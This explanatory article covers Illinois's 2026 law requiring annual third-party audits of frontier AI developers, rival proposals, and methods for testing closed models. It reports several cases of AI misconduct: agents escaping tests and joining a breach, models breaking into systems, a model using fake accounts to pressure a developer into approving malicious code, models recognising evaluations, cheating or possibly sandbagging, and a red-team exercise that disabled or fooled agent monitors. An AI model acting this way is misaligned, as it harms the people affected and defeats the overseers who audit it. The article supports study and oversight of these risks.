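From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The audited company will choose and pay the auditor, as with New York's hiring tools and the EU's online platforms. LegiScan records that the bill passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to none. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

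### What the Illinois law requires

The duty applies to large frontier developers from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, if that is later. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, for example, would qualify on 1 January 2029 and need an auditor from 1 April. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the company must then do the following each year:

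1. Hire an auditor with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings.
2. Give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, subject to security restrictions.
3. Obtain a signed report that covers compliance and internal controls, recommends improvements where the company fell short, names everyone who worked on the audit and discloses their conflicts of interest.
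4. Publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.
5. Keep the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model, plus five years.

A developer that skips the audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The law sets no date for finishing the first report, so the public may not see one until late 2028 or later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) suggests that developers consider a trial audit before the requirement takes effect.

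The auditor checks compliance with one section of the law, which requires the company to publish and follow a safety framework, release a transparency report with each new model, send summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state, and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the company reported each one. But the framework must cover how the company identifies and responds to such incidents, so the auditor would check whether the company followed its own procedure.

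This gap is odd because Illinois sets a higher standard for any federal law that might replace its own. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) explains that developers can comply by following an equivalent federal regime, but only if that regime requires independent audits. Under the statute, those audits must cover incident reporting.

### Who sees the full report

The company may redact the published report where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The state can request access to the report, but the company may make the same redactions.

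Legislators originally planned to give officials more. The table compares the law with the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 11 May. A second *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on 19 May, made all four changes shown in the table.

| Subject | Draft of 11 May | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| What the state may see | The report, with only the redactions that federal law requires | The report, with the company's ordinary redactions |
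| What the auditor must describe | Any identified noncompliance | "Material" deviations |
| Auditor's competence and independence | No specific rules | Experience with frontier safety experts; no financial interest; no fee that depends on the findings |

The auditor became more independent, but the state lost access to the findings. Suppose an auditor discovers that a company let its agents run for a week after learning that they had escaped from a test. If the company removes the details on cybersecurity grounds, the Attorney General will see the same redacted report as a journalist. He could seek the full report in a lawsuit, but he would first need a reason to sue.

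The auditor can check whether the company's redactions to its other documents were justified, but the company redacts the audit report after the auditor signs it. Nobody independent has to check those redactions. Giving officials the full report in confidence would solve this with little harm to the company, since Illinois already exempts any unredacted copy the state holds from its public records law.

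### Earlier attempts and current bills

California came close to requiring audits in 2024. According to a California Legislature analysis, Senate Bill 1047 would have made frontier developers assess their models' risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, subject to third-party audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how dangerous their uses were. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates then failed to get outside oversight into either California's 2025 law or New York's RAISE Act, though an early version of the New York bill had included an audit clause.

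The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would restore the requirement in a form that avoids several weaknesses of the Illinois law. A "third party verifier" would report each year on whether the developer had followed its framework, where the framework was too unclear to judge, and whether the developer's redactions and public statements were proper. The state could inspect the unredacted report on request. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary. From 2029, developers could use only state-accredited verifiers, and the state could withdraw accreditation.

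California's AB 1405 would regulate auditors without requiring any new audits. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an auditor would have to enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and describe its protocols before carrying out an audit that state law requires. The bill's text limits the fee to the reasonable cost of running the scheme (California Legislature, 2025). Since California does not require audits of frontier developers, the register would have little effect on them at first. Another bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have a state agency publish safety standards, including an "advanced" standard for systems that substantially exceed the minimum.

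Two members of Congress, one from each party, have released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that under the draft, large developers would hire "independent verification organizations" to audit them, and the federal government would license and oversee these organizations.

| Proposal | Status |
|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| Audit clause in New York's RAISE Act | Removed before the Act became law |
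| New York S10373 | Introduced on 15 May 2026 and sent to committee; not law by late July. It lapses at the end of 2026 unless it passes |
| California AB 1405 | Before the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025. If it did not pass in the 2026 session, its sponsor must start again |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft as of July 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | Enacted, but only requires officials to study licensed verification organisations |

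### Outside evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice calls for outside testing of models, not an audit of the company. A provider that signs must have independent evaluators assess its most powerful models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The evaluators must have relevant technical expertise and follow strict security rules. The provider gives them adequate access, which can include a version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

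A provider can avoid outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe" to another that has already been shown to comply with the Code, or if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified evaluator and failed. According to the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks.

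The exception for similar models avoids needless work when a provider makes a small update. But two models with the same benchmark scores may differ in how readily they break out of a test, which is what mattered most in the Hugging Face breach. The exception for providers that search for a suitable evaluator and fail to find one is necessary while there are few evaluators, but a provider is more likely to qualify for it if it offers evaluators little time or poor access.

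The Code also leaves the quality of the evaluation uncertain. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, and that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. But the general principles in the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognise that signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, which gives the AI Office some basis for objecting to a superficial test.

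Providers may show that they comply with the AI Act by means other than the Code of Practice (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that had not signed the code by January 2026.

Under the European approach, an outside evaluator might find that a model is good at hacking without learning that managers had ignored their own rules on testing it. An Illinois audit could reveal that violation, but an auditor might also find that managers had followed every rule without learning how dangerous the model was.

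### When the company writes the rules

Illinois law lists ten subjects that a framework must address, such as how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and how it protects unreleased models from theft. But the law does not set a maximum level of risk or a minimum amount of testing, so a company with a poor framework can pass its audit.

Suppose one developer promises that two outside teams will test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. Another promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". Each then releases a model that one outside team has tested. The auditor may have to report a material deviation by the first developer, even though it made the stricter promise, but the second has kept its promise.

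In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to choose between two readings of OpenAI's framework, knowing which one the client preferred. The Midas Project later complained that OpenAI had released three models without the risk tiers it had promised. That complaint would have been much easier to settle, because an auditor with access to internal records could have checked whether anyone had assigned the tiers.

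Defenders of this approach reply that published commitments can be tightened, because customers, journalists and legislators can compare the two developers' frameworks and ask why one promises less. A company that materially weakens its framework must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. Once several companies have made the same promise and auditors have confirmed that they can keep it, a legislature can require it of everyone. Audits help because comparing promises is of little use if nobody knows whether the companies keep them.

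This is a good reason to have such audits, but it depends on companies writing frameworks precise enough to compare, and the law gives them a reason to be vague. New York's S10373 would help by requiring the verifier to point out unclear passages. A short list of minimum commitments in the law would help more. It could specify, for example, who has the authority to stop a test and how quickly they must be able to stop it.

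Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge a company against regulations and industry best practices as well as its own policies, though they acknowledge that current regulations contain few substantive standards. Others have proposed that governments set the acceptable level of risk and let private bodies find the cheapest way to achieve it. That would leave elected officials with the hardest decision, which they have so far avoided.

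### What an audit allows an auditor to conclude

Even with good criteria, two reports with the same conclusion, "no serious problems found", can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference, based mainly on how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical work | Example of a conclusion | What it could still miss | Estimated cost |
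|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks testing one system, with some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between the company's documents and its practice; anything it hides | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of work, with deeper access to models, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret models; sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
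| 3: high | Several years of continuous monitoring, with full access | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks for tampering with hardware | The company has kept to an agreed limit on computing power, even if it tried to cheat | Unknown methods of evasion; compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

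The paper's cost estimates are very uncertain. When Brundage and colleagues published it in January 2026, they considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if heavy investment began soon. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their examples of early level 1 work include METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models committing sabotage. Level 1 work would not count as an audit by the standards of some other industries.

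The scheme is meant to prevent what the paper calls "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about a company from a correct finding about the thing examined. An auditor who found that the models OpenAI was selling in June 2026 were well controlled would have learned little about the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach. A finding can also go out of date when the company gives a model a new tool or relaxes a filter. A company might also guard its public service well but store its model weights carelessly, so that a thief could run the model without the safeguards the auditor had approved.

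Illinois law does not set an assurance level. Auditors will have a right to internal documents, which suits a level 2 audit, but the law mentions only "materials" and does not expressly let them interview staff or test a model. They should be able to determine whether a company followed its release procedure, but may not be able to tell whether the procedure works. Each report must describe the information the auditor reviewed, so readers can at least judge how far to trust it.

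Assurance levels could also mislead. Companies might advertise a "level 2 audit" as if it were a safety rating, when the level describes the auditor's confidence, not the model's safety. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

### Who could do the work

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that non-profits and government institutes together employed only a few hundred people full time to test frontier models. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had about 15 to 20. Large accounting and law firms have many more staff, who know how to examine a company's controls but rarely know how to examine a model.

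An accounting firm will most likely lead the audit and hire specialists for the technical parts. The Illinois competence rule allows this by counting experience of contracting with experts. The accountants and the specialists may each assume the other has checked something, so Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole report. They also suggest training university researchers, who have many of the necessary technical skills and could benefit from the income.

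Having few potential clients makes it harder for auditors of frontier AI developers to stay independent. In other industries, an auditor's independence is commonly considered threatened when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. A firm that only audited six frontier developers, for equal fees, would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need at least ten such clients to reach 10%, and there may not be that many. Only firms with plenty of other business could meet the usual standard, so the standard favours large accounting firms over the specialists who understand the models best.

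Many experts also own shares in the companies they would examine, often because they used to work there. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding such shares directly and require everyone else to disclose theirs. Illinois bars the auditing firm from having a financial interest in the developer, but only requires the report to disclose individual staff members' conflicts of interest. The law doesn't stop the firm from selling the developer other services, require a waiting period for people who move between the two companies, or limit how many years an auditor can serve. The EU's rules for platform audits restrict both other services and long engagements.

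### Who should pay

Auditors who want to be hired again may be even more tempted to be lenient in Illinois than in New York or the EU, because an adverse report there can expose a frontier developer to a penalty for breaking its own framework. Specialist evaluators also worry about losing the early access to models that developers give them. Even the unpaid investigators of the Hugging Face breach admitted that they wanted companies to keep inviting outsiders in, and that this had affected some of their drafting.

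Brundage and colleagues describe several alternatives. Insurers could pay for audits, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Business customers could pay, or a regulator could run a fund financed by an industry levy. Brundage and colleagues don't yet recommend any of these options because there is little evidence about how well they work, although they wanted progress by the end of 2026. The Indian experiment on pollution audits is one of the few good tests, and its results support a central fund.

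Insurance seems a weaker answer for the worst risks. An insurer can price the damage from an agent that deletes a customer's files, but it has no past losses from which to price a catastrophe. A fund would be easier to set up in Illinois than it sounds, because the law already requires large frontier developers to pay a share of the state's costs of administering it from 2027. The legislature could add the cost of audits to that fee and let the state assign the auditors.

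### The comparison with financial auditing

Financial auditing shows that outsiders can examine a company's most sensitive records every year without leaking them. Listed companies accept this because investors demand it and the law requires it. Much of the present American system is a response to the Enron scandal. The energy company collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning more from Enron for other services than for the audit. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them.

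Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI. It would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to government approval, and can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Most of its value would come from inspections, such as having a second team repeat part of an audit to see if it reaches the same conclusion. Without such checks, a developer faces no penalty for choosing the least demanding auditor, and the auditor risks little by being lenient. Illinois penalises developers but has no penalty for careless auditors and no auditor licence to revoke.

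Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that neither they nor the company wrote, but AI auditors have no equivalent. Illinois tells AI auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting that has no agreed meaning for frontier models. The closest equivalent is AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. It covers matters such as disclosing conflicts of interest and letting evaluators choose their own methods. It can make an evaluation more independent, but it does not specify how safe a model should be.

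Financial auditing also has an "expectations gap", in which the public thinks a clean audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. The gap could be wider for AI, because many people would take "passed an independent safety audit" to mean that a model is safe.

### Auditors' liability

A developer might sue an auditor over a critical report that drove away customers, and people harmed by the system might sue over a favourable report that turned out to be wrong. Specialist evaluators have far less money than the companies they examine, so a single lawsuit could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditors will therefore refuse to examine the riskiest systems, where outside scrutiny matters most.

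Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. Illinois law provides none and leaves other legal duties and remedies in place. Protection makes sense for an auditor who did careful work and missed something, but total immunity would remove one of the few reasons to be careful, particularly in a state that does not license auditors. It could also leave victims with nobody to sue if developers received similar protection for passing an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that giving developers broad legal protection in exchange for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

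A conditional safe harbour also needs somebody to define accepted practice, so the problem of liability leads back to the lack of standards.

### Whether mandates are premature

Critics can reasonably argue that legislators should wait until those standards exist. Auditors who don't know what to look for tend to check what is easy to document. Companies then work to satisfy the checklist, and the public gets false reassurance. If the law requires more audits than qualified people can perform, it rewards firms that work quickly and badly. Standards written too early could also entrench poor methods, since standards bodies often take years to revise them and AI models change within months. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, share several of these concerns.

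But standards rarely develop without practice. Auditors learn which records are useful by asking for them, and companies have little reason to help write a demanding standard that nobody will apply to them. Auditors can also check some claims now, without a settled science of AI safety, such as whether a company ran the tests it said it ran, or whether the person responsible for safety could actually delay a release. MultiState notes that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

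Waiting may let weak practices become normal anyway. The six companies that made a voluntary agreement with the White House are due to hire their auditors this month, but there is no agreed public standard for what the auditors should examine or publish. A legal mandate can at least set the terms that don't depend on technical progress, such as who sees the full report and who is barred from doing the audit.

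New York's S10373 offers a sensible way to develop the remaining audit standards. Developers would choose their own verifiers until 2029, while the state used the early reports to write rules on accreditation, access and the minimum contents of a report. The state would then review those rules every year. Illinois has no comparable plan for improving its audits. Its agency must recommend any changes to the law in a yearly report, starting by 1 January 2029, but it may have to base them on audit reports that the companies have redacted.

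## Testing a closed model

Anyone who audits a frontier developer will eventually have to test a model that only the developer can fully inspect. The auditor chooses which claim to test, identifies the exact model version, gets access, draws a sample, runs the tests, reports how uncertain the result is, and repeats the work after updates.

### Settling the claim and the version

A company might say that its health chatbot, which handles 10 million conversations a day, "gives safe advice about medicines". Nobody can test that claim until someone defines unsafe advice and decides how much of it is too much. A testable claim would be that the chatbot, as customers use it, recommends more than the maximum dose on the packet in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations. A pharmacist can check whether a conversation includes such a recommendation, and a statistician can work out how many conversations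 the pharmacist needs to check.

The words "as customers use it" matter because customers use more than the model itself. The company adds hidden instructions to each conversation, filters questions and answers, and may connect the model to a drug database. Changing any of these can change the advice. The auditor should therefore record these settings, the date, and a hash of the weights, a short code that changes if the weights file changes. An auditor with only the public product can record little more than the date and the model's name, and one name can cover several versions.

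The version an auditor tests may also differ from the one customers use. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high score for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the public version later ranked far lower. An auditor can check for this by opening an ordinary customer account, putting the same questions to both versions and comparing the answers.

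### What each kind of access can support

| Access | Claims it can support | Claims it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | The product gave this answer on this date; it failed at this rate under these conditions | The model lacks a dangerous ability; a filter, not the model, stopped the answer; unreleased versions are safe |
| Interface without filters | What the model does when the filters fail; how much protection the filters add | Customers are safe; further training would not bring out a hidden ability |
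| Reasoning traces and logs | What an agent did and in what order; whether it wrote about cheating; how people really use the system | The model had no motive it did not write down; nothing happened outside the logs |
| Weights | Whether a little more training restores an ability; how the model stands up to the strongest known attacks | Nobody will ever find a better attack; the company follows its own rules |
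| Training records | Whether training rewarded a behaviour; whether the test questions were in the training data | How the model will act in a new situation; that one part of training caused a failure, unless someone retrains without it |
| Staff interviews | Who knew of a problem and who could stop a test; which records to ask for | How the model behaves; anything that no record confirms |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full argument that auditors need more than the public interface. A tester who can only send questions learns how the model answers the ones they thought to ask, out of a practically endless number. They often can't tell why the model failed, so they can't tell whether a repair removed the cause or only one symptom.

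With the weights, a tester can calculate which changes to a question would most increase the chance of a harmful answer. They can also train the model a little further to check whether it still contains knowledge it refuses to share, which may include how to make a toxin. If a few hundred training examples are enough to make the model explain, anyone who stole the weights could get the explanation too. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see the developer's documents, data and internal test results.

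Later proposals, including the one from Brundage and colleagues, mostly take this as their starting point. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on testing through the public interface, and argues that every audit should include at least that. Such tests give direct evidence about the system, work whatever the model's design, and are easy to repeat, so a journalist can check the result for the price of a subscription. But the paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. That holds only if customers get the version that was tested, and if the model behaves the same way when it detects a test.

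Interface tests are also weak evidence that a model cannot do something. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release, and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Deeper access alone would not have solved this, because METR also lacked hard enough tasks. A little extra information from Anthropic did support METR's view that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend.

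Reasoning traces can also help show whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning. The review helped METR judge deliberate underperformance unlikely, and it found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions also made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

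A trace is more informative if the model cannot do difficult reasoning without writing it down. METR later got information from four developers about the design of their best models, and its *Progress Report March* (2026) concludes that none of these models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without a written trace. An outsider could not have established that from the traces alone. It may also change, since *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

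Interviews are easy to overinterpret. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company was improving its models only about twice as fast as before. The interviews were more useful for explanation. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them.

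### How many tests are enough

Suppose the auditor puts *n* questions to the health chatbot and finds no dangerous doses. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance of that clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For small rates, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

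| Tests with no failures | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures a day at that rate, in 10 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3 in 100 | 300,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

So the company needs about 300,000 clean tests to support its claim, and even then the chatbot could be giving 100 people a dangerous dose every day. A hundred clean tests provide almost no evidence about rare failures.

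If a single dangerous dose turns up in 300,000 tests, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 1 in 63,000, and the auditor can no longer support the claim. The company may repair the fault and ask for another try, but the repaired chatbot is a new version, so the auditor has to start counting again. The auditor also needs new questions, because the company could have tuned the repair to the old ones.

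Marking the answers also introduces errors. At one minute each, 300,000 answers would take a pharmacist 5,000 hours, so the auditor will probably use another AI model to mark them. If that model detects only half of the dangerous doses, the real upper bound is twice as high, at 1 in 50,000. The auditor can estimate how many it misses by mixing in answers that a pharmacist has already marked as dangerous.

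### Why real use breaks the calculation

The rule of three assumes that tests are independent and drawn from real customer conversations, but usually neither is true.

The upper bound on the failure rate assumes that tests are independent. Repeats of the same question tend to give similar results, so adding questions helps much more than adding repeats. Suppose an auditor writes 1,000 questions and asks each one 300 times, for 300,000 tests. If every repeat gave the same result, the auditor would really have 1,000 tests and an upper bound of 3 in 1,000. With a milder correlation of 0.1 between repeats, the 300,000 tests are equivalent to about 9,700 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 1 in 3,200.

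Making the tests representative is harder, because the auditor may not know what customers ask. Suppose 1 in 1,000 conversations is in Welsh, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in 1 in 100 of those but never in English. The overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, or 100 failures a day. An auditor who tests only in English will never find the problem, while one who suspects it and runs 300 tests in Welsh has a 95% chance of finding it. Knowing where to look can therefore reduce the number of tests needed a thousandfold, and usage logs are often the best guide.

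For deliberate misuse, the effort an attacker needs is a more useful measure than the average failure rate. People who want a harmful answer don't pick their questions at random, and if a trick works once in 1,000 attempts, someone who can automate 3,000 attempts will very probably succeed.

The assumption that tests are independent is even harder to defend for agents. One run may contain thousands of actions, each depending on the one before. Agents that can communicate may also fail together, as OpenAI's did when hundreds of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, so it would make no sense to count 700 agents as 700 independent tests.

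Logs can reveal failures too rare for any realistic test programme to catch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company followed up three break-ins it had found among 141,000 test transcripts. That search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to share with METR. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts with simple software and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

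If each incident filled one transcript, an auditor would have had to read about 254 million of the 481 million transcripts, picked at random, for a 95% chance of finding at least one incident. But all four incidents happened in tests that were built by the same outside partner and should not have had internet access, so someone checking network settings might have found the problem in an afternoon. The search also relied on one of Anthropic's models to judge the behaviour of others, so an outside auditor would want to recheck a random sample, including transcripts that the first scan did not flag.

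### Reporting the result and repeating the test

A careful auditor would report more about the chatbot than "no problems found". They might write that they found no recommendation above the maximum dose in 300,000 test conversations in English and Welsh, using the version and settings on sale on 1 March. They would also give the upper bound, explain how they chose the questions, state how many dangerous answers the marking model missed in a separate check, and list the uses that the tests left out, such as conversations with photographs of packets.

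An audit result can become outdated at any time, because a developer can change a model without changing its name, or change its hidden instructions without changing the model. Computer scientists Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou found in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Critics replied that the model had probably changed how it tended to answer rather than lost an ability, but even so, the March result no longer described its performance in June.

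Some developers let customers choose a dated version that is supposed to stay fixed, and an auditor should use one where it exists. On other services, the auditor can send the same few hundred questions every night and check whether the answers shift by more than the model's ordinary variation. This won't show what changed, but the auditor will know when to ask the developer about a possible change.

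A full retest after every small update would be too expensive. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse automatically when those conditions no longer hold. In the chatbot's case, a new drug database might require a few thousand tests of the affected medicines, while new weights would require repeating the whole programme. Auditors can reuse old questions to check whether a known fault has returned, but they also need new ones because the old ones may be in the training data.

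### When a model recognises the test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual. AISI found that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model acts as its developer intends. This does not show that the model changed its behaviour as a result, but a tester who sees good behaviour from such a model cannot assume that customers will see it too.

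It is harder to measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior than to detect that suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a review in which Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity. In 43% of audit transcripts, the review linked the model's awareness of a test to a real choice it made. According to cheema, the company published little about whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Only someone with the weights could have produced the 43% figure, and even with that access, this more important question remained open.

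The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. In an AISI test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models being more aware that they were being tested.

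Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July test and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such conduct as important evidence even if the model appears to think nothing is real. An auditor should be more sceptical of a good result and check it against logs of ordinary use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test.

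### METR's assessment of four developers

METR has had some of the deepest outside access so far. In May 2026 it published its first assessment across several companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI agents.

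METR examined whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not to keep it going against a determined effort to shut it down. Testing a public chatbot could not have supported this finding, because it depended on access to the companies' unreleased models and internal monitoring. METR wrote in its June progress report that this access let it show the risk was limited in this way without the caveats its earlier work had needed.

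The assessment also drew on an exercise inside Anthropic, in which a METR researcher spent three weeks acting as a misbehaving model and trying to defeat the company's monitoring of its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have flagged the attempts almost immediately. METR therefore thought it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because the companies can read their reasoning.

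The report's best-known figure, its 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour, is a less impressive product of that access. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* gives the sources:

| Source | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own tests of the models that companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's published system cards, which describe each new model and its tests | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Private disclosures by the companies | 2 |

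More than half of the entries came from public documents, and the companies privately contributed only two. The total doesn't measure how often agents misbehave, because METR chose its 18 as the most interesting of more than 100 cases of cheating. It also doesn't show which company has the worst agents, since a company that publishes detailed accounts will supply more entries. METR found no case where an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, but it acknowledges that the companies may have missed worse incidents or not reported them.

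The terms protected METR's independence better than older agreements. The companies could not veto the report, although they could remove or anonymise their own non-public information. Any company could also withdraw before approving the use of its information, and METR would not tell the public that it had. METR admits that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. A reader can take the general conclusion seriously, but silence about any one company is not evidence in its favour.

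### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The second assessment looked at one company in more depth, with METR examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked on this from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, and forecasts. Brinsa reports that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to run the unreleased models itself.

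In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not report what that evidence showed.

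The benchmark analysis remained public. It gives a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, but other reasonable methods give figures between 1.1 and 2.9. Readers can therefore check the least certain part of the case, but must trust METR on much of the rest. METR considers this far from ideal.

Access let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate on the central estimate, but readers would hardly have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's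 Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR disclosed that Anthropic dropped a planned check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check was on how Anthropic divided computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work. Both disclosures count in METR's favour, but an auditor with a legal right to the records could still have done the computing check.

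The terms of outside assessments still vary a good deal, even for the same evaluator and company.

| Work | Access | The company's control over publication | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers, May 2026 | Internal models, raw reasoning and private information | Could withdraw silently, and redact its own information | No important redactions beyond those METR noted |
| METR's review of another part of Anthropic's August report, October 2026 | The internal report only | Could veto the review or redact any part | No redactions |
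| METR on Anthropic's research, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | May ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports planned |

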